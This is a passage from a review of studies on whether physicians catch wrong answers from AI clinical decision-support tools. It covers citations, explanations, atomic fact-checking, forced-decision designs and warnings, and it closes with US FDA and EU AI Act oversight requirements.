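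The small numbers also make the size of the effect uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of keeping a right answer is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but the true difference could be much smaller than 57 points.

The experiment did not include a group that saw CORA's answer without citations or a group that answered twice without seeing CORA's answer. Some of the 110 corrections could therefore have come from CORA's answer alone or from reconsidering the question. Reconsidering probably contributed little, because physicians never reached the right answer in the 44 decisions where CORA and their first answer were both wrong. However, CORA's wrong answer may have led them away from the right one.

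The study also differs from practice in hiding the names of sources. A well-known guideline's name might make a wrong answer more convincing, while the name or date of a poor source might help physicians catch it. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

### Wrong advice without sources

Physicians also follow wrong advice that comes without citations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-4o. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual reference works. About 70% of the physicians in each of the study's two groups consulted ChatGPT, according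 to NEJM Clinician.

Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the original recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps.

| | Advice without planted errors | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
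|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Because physicians were randomly assigned, the trial shows that the altered advice caused the lower scores, whereas the CORA study can't establish a causal effect of citations. But the trial compares bad advice with good advice and has no group that worked without advice. Suppose a physician would score 75% alone and 85% with good advice. If she recognized bad advice and ignored it, she would still score ten points lower than she would have with good advice. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from missing the benefit of good advice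 rather than from believing the errors. Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but to measure how much of it automation bias caused, they would need either each physician's own diagnosis before the advice or a group without advice.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave all 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. They saw all the signals together, so the trial can't show which ones helped.

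### Written reasoning

A system can also explain an answer in its own words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan, and typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

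- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short reason for each
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

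Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Those who saw a single diagnosis with a brief explanation did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. These results don't support the conclusion that step-by-step reasoning exposes errors, because the first rate should then have been clearly lower than the other two.

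The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best partly because they received slightly better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong, but that analysis left out the cases where the format made the most difference to the advice.

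Radiologists did worst with wrong advice when it came as a list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, even though the alternatives were on the screen. Each group saw a somewhat different set of wrong diagnoses, so these rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the results give little reason to expect that showing alternatives is enough to make physicians question the system's first choice.

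In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from an earlier study. Umerenkov and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a substantial number of errors. This shows that explanations persuade physicians, but not that explanations help physicians tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

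### Explanations on medical images

Before language models came into wide use, most experiments of this kind involved programs that read medical images. These programs usually explain their answers by highlighting the part of the image that influenced them. A physician can look at that area but can't tell from the highlighting why it matters.

In a 2023 randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (also summarized by Bokov and colleagues), clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a deliberately biased program. The biased advice lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove this effect.

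*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared types of explanation for chest X-rays. The 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). The type of explanation affected their performance and trust, even when they were not aware of it. According to Chanda and colleagues, highlighting made radiologists quicker to defer to the assistant, whether it was right or wrong. If physicians don't notice how an explanation affects them, asking which display they prefer will not reveal the problem.

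Two other experiments had different results on whether such explanations add anything to the program's answer. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their average accuracy across images with and without lesions was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the explanations must have helped them recognize healthy images. The share of healthy images classified correctly works out at about 77% with explanations and 68% without. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when a person can check it easily, because a radiologist can look at a marked spot and see that it is harmless.

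In the other experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the program's prediction, and finally with highlighting as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the highlighting raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Average accuracy again does not show how the neurosurgeons responded to the wrong predictions.

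Experience only partly protects physicians from accepting wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
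|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test without wrong suggestions would not have shown the advantage of experience. Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, this study compared good advice with bad advice, so the drop in accuracy does not isolate the harm from bad advice.

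### A clinical trial against a model's prediction

In these experiments, the explanation came from the same system as the answer. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) instead gave physicians independent evidence that could contradict the system, in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. They asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments, labelled only "red" and "blue", for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

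The physicians first saw the results of a simulated randomized trial, which always showed better survival with red. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for the individual patient and could change their choice. Finally, they learned how well the model had performed in tests and whether its training data had included patients like this one.

For one patient who would have qualified for the trial, the model predicted that the red treatment would bring no survival benefit and worse side effects. Twenty-eight of the 32 physicians (88%) switched to the blue treatment before they knew anything about how good the model was. For another patient, 23 (72%) switched to blue based on the model's prediction. When they then learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients, their average confidence fell, but only three physicians changed their choice again.

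Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a tendency toward automation bias. This is debatable, because the data were invented and neither treatment was the right answer. A physician may reasonably prefer a prediction for her patient to a trial average, especially if the patient would not have qualified for the trial. The result is more informative about timing, because the physicians learned of the model's weakness after acting on its prediction, and this lowered their confidence but changed few decisions. A clinician who reads an answer before its sources receives the information in the same order.

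### Why the physician and lay results differ

The CORA study seems to contradict an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who tested lay people with an invented system called Theta. The lay people rejected 21.8% of wrong answers shown alone and 31.8% of those shown with sources. In the CORA study, physicians were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources. In the CORA study, all the physicians saw sources, and Chanda and colleagues compared sources that looked supportive with sources that didn't. Sources can help on average even if convincing ones do harm, as long as enough of the others expose a mistake.

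Overall, the physicians kept 64.6% of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The study doesn't show whether the sources raised or lowered that share, because no group of physicians saw CORA's answers without them. The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't supply the missing baseline, because its physicians did not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice.

The experiments also differ in ways that could produce a real difference between the two groups:

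- Theta's users could click through to whole web pages, where they might come across facts that contradicted the answer. The physicians saw only the texts that CORA had listed as the basis for its answer, with sentences highlighted.
- Theta's users opened a source in only 26% of the cases that had any, while the physicians had to rate every source. Someone who opens a source by choice may already suspect a mistake.
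- The Theta result mostly measures whether people can overcome a common misconception, whereas RSR measures whether a physician can defend a right answer she already has.

Professional knowledge may also matter, but it could help or hurt. A dermatologist is better able to see that a passage can be about the right disease without settling the question. She is also used to changing her mind when she reads a guideline, which is good practice only if the passage applies to the patient.

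### An experiment that would settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately. Researchers would pair both right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that are only on the same topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources at all. A source that supports a wrong answer would have to be flawed or outdated. Another group should see the sources the system retrieves in normal use, because that is what a hospital would be buying.

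Physicians would answer each question and state their confidence before seeing the system's answer. The researchers would choose the display at random, so a physician's earlier opinion could not determine which sources she saw. They would then use the results for wrong answers to distinguish between the explanations.

| Right answers that physicians keep when the system is wrong | What this would indicate |
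|---|---|
| Fewer with on-topic sources than with no sources | The appearance of support causes physicians to defer |
| As many with on-topic sources as with no sources | Earlier doubts or differences between questions probably explain much of the gap in the CORA study |
| More with normally retrieved sources than with no sources | Sources help physicians on average, as they helped Theta's users |

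The first and third results could both occur, which would confirm that sources help on average but do harm when they only look supportive.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which clinicians chose insulin doses with advice from a program. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the program's reasons for its recommended dose without telling the clinicians. The same approach would work with citations.

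The main practical difficulty is collecting enough cases in which the physician is right and the system is wrong. The CORA study had 48 such cases among 736 decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between physicians keeping 65% and 50% of their right answers, researchers would need roughly 165 such cases for each display. At the CORA study's rate, that would take about 160 physicians per display, each answering 16 questions. If researchers made half of the system's answers wrong, about 40 physicians per display would be enough. Both figures are minimums because the calculation assumes that decisions by the same physician are independent.

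The researchers should also require only half of the physicians to rate the sources and leave the others free to ignore them. If every physician had to rate the sources, the experiment would show how physicians respond to sources they have been made to read, as the CORA study did, but not how many wrong answers they catch when nobody asks them to read the sources.

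## Aids to checking: claim-by-claim verdicts, quotations and forced checks

Developers have tried to make checking easier by having software do part of it, or harder to skip by changing what the clinician sees and when. Some studies of these aids test whether the software finds errors, but fewer test whether people who use the aids reject more wrong answers.

| Aid | What the clinician gets | Evidence so far |
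|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim verdicts | A verdict and a guideline passage for each claim | Tests of the software's detection of false claims; a trial of clinicians' trust |
| Verbatim quotations | Words that software has matched to the source | Tests of the software alone |
| Deciding first | No answer until she has given her own | Experiments on how people respond to wrong advice |
| Literature for and against | Studies that favour or oppose the advice | Interviews with clinicians |
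| Accuracy warnings | A rating and a traffic light | A trial with planted errors, scored on overall reasoning |
| Support labels | Whether a source establishes the claim or only shares its topic | Proposal |
| Weak-retrieval warnings | A notice that the search found little | Proposal |

### How atomic fact-checking works

An atomic claim is a single checkable statement that comes from splitting an answer into parts. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a system that checks such claims against medical guidelines, mainly on prostate and breast cancer. In the main version, GPT-4o does all the reading and writing:

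1. It answers the question from the seven guideline passages closest to it.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims, typically about seven.
3. The system searches the guidelines again for each claim, and GPT-4o uses the seven closest passages to mark the claim TRUE or FALSE.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each FALSE claim and checks the new version, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims.

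Searching separately for each claim can find text that the first search missed. A search for "bladder infection in pregnancy" may rank the warning about nitrofurantoin too low, while a search for "nitrofurantoin is safe at 38 weeks" is more likely to find it. Vladika and colleagues found that retrieving new passages for each claim caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than reusing the first set.

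Splitting an answer into claims can also hide an error. Suppose the system splits the nitrofurantoin answer into "nitrofurantoin is a first-choice treatment for bladder infection in pregnancy" and "the patient is 38 weeks pregnant". A guideline supports the first claim. The question supports the second, and the system accepts the question as a source so that it doesn't mark the patient's details as false. Both claims pass, although together they lead to the wrong drug. The system can catch the error only if one claim contains both the drug and the week of pregnancy.

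### How many false claims it finds

Vladika and colleagues compared the verdicts with human judgements on four sets of questions. They had refined the system on the first set. The third consisted of real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment.

| | Prostate cancer, used for refining | New prostate and breast cancer questions | Tumour-board cases | Neurology questions |
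|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| False claims marked FALSE | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| FALSE verdicts that were right | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

On the three sets that played no part in refining the system, about half of the false claims kept a TRUE verdict.

The early results looked better because they came from the first set. *Development and Validation of a Fact-Checking Algorithm*, a conference abstract by Domres, Vladika and colleagues, reported an F1 of 71% on 40 questions, with 50% of hallucinations and 58% of inaccuracies found. In the final paper, the detection rates for hallucinations and inaccuracies are 38% and 50% on the new cancer questions, and about 25% each on the tumour-board cases. The paper's headline figure of 80% of hallucinations found comes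 from a different model, MedGemma, on the questions used for refining.

Half of the tumour-board answers improved, which is the most encouraging result for clinical use. These answers were also longer, with about 13 claims each, so there was more to correct. However, only one medically trained scientist judged them, supervised by the physician who had written the system's prompts, while four blinded raters judged the answers to the new cancer questions. The figures were also different in the preprint by Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), where 40% of the tumour-board answers improved and 97% of the FALSE verdicts were right.

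Checking claims one by one sometimes improves an answer less than self-refine, a simpler method in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer. On a separate test of how well answers follow guidelines, claim-by-claim checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while self-refine raised it to 28.3. The two methods did about equally well with three newer Gemini models, and claim-by-claim checking did much better with a very small Llama model. Claim-by-claim checking also processes about ten times as much text as writing the answer alone, which makes it slower and more expensive.

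Its advantage over self-refine is that it gives the clinician a passage to read for each claim. GPT-4o ranked the correct passage first for 75% of claims and in the top three for 92%. A display with only the top-ranked passage would therefore show the clinician the wrong one for about a quarter of claims.

### When a false claim gets a TRUE verdict

The system rewrites the claims it marks FALSE, so nearly all the errors left in the final answer are in claims it marked TRUE. If the display includes the verdicts, the clinician sees TRUE on both correct and incorrect claims. The published percentages imply that the 40 tumour-board answers contained very roughly 30 false claims marked TRUE, but because the percentages are rounded, the number could be anywhere from about 15 to 45.

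Whether clinicians accept fewer errors with the check depends on how they respond to the marks. For illustration, suppose a system removes 47 of 100 errors and a physician normally catches 65% of errors, about the rate at which physicians in the CORA study kept their right answers when the system was wrong. That rate fell to 35% when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer.

| Situation | Errors the physician accepts, out of 100 |
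|---|---|
| No automatic check; she catches 65% | 35 |
| Automatic check; she still catches 65% of the rest | 19 |
| Automatic check; a TRUE verdict lowers her rate to 35% | 34 |
| Automatic check; she stops checking altogether | 53 |

In the third row, the reassurance cancels nearly all the benefit of the automatic check. Reassurance does less harm to readers who would have caught few errors anyway. A reader who catches 30% of errors alone accepts 70 out of 100 without the check, and at most 53 with it, even if she stops looking for errors herself. An automatic check of this quality is therefore safer for readers who know little about the subject than for experts who would otherwise be alert.

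These figures combine a system's performance on single claims with physicians' decisions on whole questions, so they only illustrate the trade-off. The closest experimental evidence concerns explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive different kinds of AI explanation or none. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so it would have been a poor guide to when to check further.

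A display could reduce the risk by showing each corrected claim beside its original version, because a clinician who sees only the final text can't tell that anything was corrected. SourceCheckup's results suggested that unsupported statements cluster in particular answers, so a clinician who saw two corrections in an answer would have reason to distrust the rest of it.

### The trial of clinicians' trust

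Clinicians trust recommendations more when these come with claim-by-claim checks. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of cancer treatment advice, collected 7,476 ratings from 356 clinicians, or 21 each. Trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Vladika and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the trial, say the comparison was with traditional approaches to explaining AI.

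An increase of almost 40 percentage points is far larger than the effects of plain citations on trust, and with so many ratings it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figures can't show whether clinicians became better at rejecting wrong recommendations. Evidence of that would have to come from recommendations known to be wrong, with trust in them falling or rising less than trust in correct ones.

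The most informative cases would be recommendations containing a false claim that the system had marked TRUE. The automatic check has missed these errors, and the guideline passage beside them may be on topic and look convincing.

### Quotations that software can match

A system can also quote its source word for word, and software can then confirm that the words appear there. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested how requiring quotations affects a model's answers. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomized cancer trials and asked whether each trial had accepted patients with localized cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear". Each model did the task three times giving only a label and three times giving a label and a supporting quotation.

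Software then searched the abstract for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring differences in spacing. Finally, each of the three models judged whether each quotation supported its label.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without and with a quotation | 78.5% → 77.5% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 78.5% → 72.5% |
| Runs with a usable label, without and with a quotation | 86.2% → 84.3% | 98.3% → 92.8% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
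| Quotations that matched the abstract | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Labels with a supportive quotation, depending on the judge | 74–79% | 48–59% | 67–74% |

Only Claude's fall in accuracy was statistically significant. All three models gave fewer usable labels when they had to quote, partly because they answered "unclear" more often. That may be acceptable in medicine, where admitting uncertainty is better than guessing.

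The quotations were almost always genuine, but many did not justify the label. Gemini had the most accurate labels but the weakest quotations, so a reader who judged the models by their quotations would have ranked it last. The judges saw each label and quotation without the rest of the abstract, so they may have rejected some quotations that made sense in context.

A wrong answer can come with a genuine quotation that supports it. The two people who labelled the trials disagreed on nine. In seven of these, the abstract mentioned only metastatic cancer, but the full paper showed that patients with localized cancer could also take part. A model that labelled such a trial "metastatic" could quote the abstract exactly and still be wrong. This was the most common kind of error among the models. Similarly, an exact-match check would pass the sentence recommending nitrofurantoin in pregnancy and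 miss the warning two paragraphs later.

A match also doesn't prove that the model used the quoted text. The model may have seen a published trial during training and may recognize it from its title or registration number. Another study by Windisch tests for this by changing the reported outcome and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. An exact match rules out invented wording, but a clinician still has to judge whether the quoted text answers the question for her patient.

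### Deciding before seeing the answer

Other designs leave the evidence unchanged and try to make people think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call these designs cognitive forcing functions and base them on research into medical decisions. One makes the user decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. The paper's starting point is that people seldom analyse each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general habit of following or ignoring the system.

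The forcing designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. However, people trusted and preferred the designs with which they performed worse, so a developer who let users choose the design might well discard the one that helped them most. The benefit was greater for people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly assigned 623 lay participants and 153 primary care physicians either to answer before seeing a program's suggestion or to see the suggestion first. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who had physicians rank case analyses.) The lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the physicians named skin diseases. When the program was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its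 suggestion first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on the version of the study published in August 2026, adds that physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

This is the best evidence that asking clinicians to decide first can protect them from wrong advice. But the study used images, and physicians can't look up a photograph in a guideline. The study is also less reassuring about physicians in general than its summary suggests. Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient to the program's errors, but these physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had few right answers to lose. About 2.5 of the 12 suggestions each physician received were wrong. If the 11.5% applied to those cases too, the half of the physicians who answered first had only about 22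 right answers in total that wrong suggestions could displace.

Deciding on an answer before seeing the system's is not enough by itself. Every physician in the CORA study answered first and also rated the sources, yet they gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers for CORA's wrong ones. A clinician who asks because she has no idea of the answer also has no initial answer to compare with the system's.

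Giving people only part of an explanation is a milder way to make them think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions in two experiments, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and another with 210 people who corrected spelling and grammar. In both tasks, people could check the suggestion for themselves, but a clinician who sees only part of a guideline passage may miss an exception she needs.

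Forced checks may also be unnecessary if checking takes little effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit, and reports settings in which explanations reduced overreliance. On this view, a busy doctor who skips a long guideline might read the decisive sentence if it were easier to find.

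### Literature for and against the advice

Qian Yang and colleagues at Cornell University found that clinicians often refer to the scientific literature when they check one another's suggestions. For *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), they designed a tool for checking an AI system's suggestions in the same way. It uses GPT-3 to find and summarize relevant studies, including evidence against a suggestion. According to Newswise, Yang thinks it isn't enough to teach doctors how an AI system makes its predictions.

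The stated aim is for clinicians to accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, which is the right aim for catching errors. In an interview with Healio (2023), Yang described prototypes for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care, which the team assessed by interviewing clinicians. Interviews can show that clinicians find the approach natural, but not how many wrong suggestions they would reject.

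A search for reasons not to give nitrofurantoin late in pregnancy would look directly for the warning that a search with the draft answer tends to miss. But a language model can also find or invent objections to good advice, and showing lay readers arguments for both sides led them to reject more of a model's correct verdicts. A tool that quotes real studies might do better than one that writes arguments, and a trial could test this by including suggestions known to be wrong.

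### Support labels and warnings

A support label would tell the clinician whether a source establishes a claim, contradicts it or is merely on the same topic. No published trial appears to have tested whether such labels help readers catch wrong answers, but the experiment by Windisch and colleagues suggests they would be somewhat informative. When the researchers kept only the labels whose quotation a judge found supportive, Claude's F1, averaged over the possible labels, rose from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on the judge. However, the judges disagreed on some quotations. GPT-5.2 accepted 48% of Gemini's quotations, while Gemini accepted 59%.

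Even labels that matched physicians' own judgement would miss many errors. Labels based on the physicians' ratings in the study by Chanda and colleagues would have marked 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers as supported, which could have made clinicians less likely to question them. A more useful label might show clinicians what to look up by noting what the source doesn't cover, as in "recommends this drug in pregnancy; no mention of the last weeks".

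The evidence for warnings is slightly better. Orson Xu, who led the dermatology study, argues in the Columbia DBMI article that a good health AI should sometimes tell users not to rely heavily on its answer. The closest test of this idea is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial of a traffic light and other accuracy signals. It found a gain of 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small. The score measures diagnostic reasoning as a whole, so it doesn't show how many planted errors physicians caught. The traffic light also rated the advice rather than the quality of any retrieved evidence.

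Physicians may see a warning without understanding it. In the study by Hussain and colleagues, physicians rated a model as more reliable after reading about how well it had performed in tests, but most could not describe those tests.

A warning about weak retrieval also has to be rare enough for people to notice it. CORA already checks whether its search has found sufficient evidence, so a developer could display the result as a warning. On the questions Chanda and colleagues used to compare models, the warning would have appeared for 55% of the multiple-choice questions and 56% of the new case reports. Clinicians who see a warning on about half of all answers will probably learn to ignore it. A stricter threshold for showing the warning would make it rarer, but more answers with weak evidence would appear without it.

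## What law and products ask of the clinician who checks

In the United States, software that recommends a treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is meant to let a health professional independently review the basis for the recommendation. European law requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Both approaches depend on the clinician having enough time and information to catch a wrong answer.

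### The four US criteria

Congress created the US exemption in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it reads the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not for acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
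2. It is for displaying, analysing or printing medical information, such as a patient's details, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It is for supporting or giving recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is for enabling the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the intent is not for her to rely primarily on them.

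A system that answers doctors' typed questions from guidelines should meet the first two criteria easily. It would fail the first if it also interpreted a photograph of a rash, and the third if it advised patients instead of professionals. The fourth criterion is usually the difficult one for a system that cites sources.

All four criteria concern what the software is for, so a product could meet the fourth even if few clinicians opened a source. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to check whether their product meets this criterion, but it does not describe the test or recommend that it include wrong answers.

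### What FDA expects a product to show

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends much more than a citation. Its recommendations are not binding, and a developer can make independent review possible in another way. The table applies the main recommendations to the wrong answer about nitrofurantoin at 38 weeks of pregnancy.

| What FDA recommends | What the clinician might see (invented) |
|---|---|
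| Sources that the user can identify and open, with a date or version | The guideline's name and year, with a link to the full text |
| The patient information the software used, and anything missing | "Used: bladder infection, 38 weeks pregnant. Missing: allergies, kidney function." |
| How the patient's details match the source's criteria | "The guideline recommends this drug in pregnancy. Its advice for the last weeks was not checked." |
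| How the developers built and tested the software, including its limits | "Not tested on questions about late pregnancy." |

A citation alone covers only the first row. The second and third rows would be more useful here because they direct the clinician to the week of pregnancy, which the decision depends on.

Two of FDA's examples show how it judges whether clinicians can independently review software's recommendations. In the first, software ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the clinician the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings and contraindications from current drug labels. FDA considers this enough for independent review. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does not provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies, or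 show considerations such as label warnings. FDA classes this software as a device.

Showing the label's contraindications would probably have exposed the nitrofurantoin error, since drug labels rule out using the drug close to birth. The clinician wouldn't need to suspect a problem or search for the warning. However, the software would have to retrieve the right label and display the right part.

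The guidance is less clear about faithfulness. The law refers to "the basis" of a recommendation, and FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. FDA mentions AI and machine learning as possible methods but does not discuss citations that a system adds after it writes an answer. A developer could argue that a guideline is the basis in the sense that matters to a doctor, because she can judge the recommendation against it.

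### What changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA replaced its September 2022 final guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction to the new version on 29 January. The statute stayed the same, but FDA's reading of it became more permissive.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
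| A risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | FDA applies the same non-enforcement policy to several examples |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, although some examples still cite both |
| Description of the software | Inputs, logic or methods, data and validation | A similar list, with detail suited to the user and the most relevant information first |

FDA material from the time confirms the stricter reading. *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, an FDA web page that summarizes the 2022 guidance, lists risk scores and time-critical outputs as examples of devices. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an FDA webinar on the guidance, an official explained that people given a single output are more likely to accept it without considering other information. The full 2022 text, which Innolitics transcribed in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), contains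 the same argument. The 2026 guidance still covers automation bias but no longer includes the warning about single outputs.

This change matters for question-answering systems, which often give one answer. One of the new non-enforcement examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This is close to the nitrofurantoin case but doesn't mention pregnancy. The policy applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, and FDA does not explain who decides this. Software that wrongly presents nitrofurantoin as the only suitable drug could appear to qualify, even though cefalexin is also available.

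The evidence for the old rule was not especially strong either. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those who saw a single diagnosis, so requiring several options might have done little to prevent overreliance.

In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm's comparison of the two texts, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) welcome the lighter disclosure because developers had struggled to explain their software without revealing trade secrets. They also question whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and note that it made the changes without first seeking public comment.

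Shorter explanations could help busy clinicians, who are more likely to read one paragraph than a technical report. But the software then has to select the most relevant information. If its search missed the warning about late pregnancy, the shorter explanation would omit that warning too.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, in order to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The design must also help those overseeing the system stay aware that they may rely too much on its output.

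These duties do not yet apply. Amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The original Act put medical devices under Annex I, so the later date should apply to AI systems that count as high-risk because they are medical devices. A manufacturer would still need to check how the amended annex treats its product. A tool that only helps doctors search the literature may not be a medical device.

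In the United States, making human review possible can help take a product out of device regulation. But in the EU, human oversight is one of several duties for a product that is already high-risk, so providing a list of sources does not release the developer from the others.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the duty to make users aware of automation bias and describes an uneven division of responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. This division matters because a provider can add an on-screen warning, but a hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees in an afternoon. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It does not set a minimum time for checking an answer,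 so any claim to protected time would probably have to rest on "support".

Awareness alone may not change much. The physicians in the trial with planted errors had trained in evaluating AI output, but the altered advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

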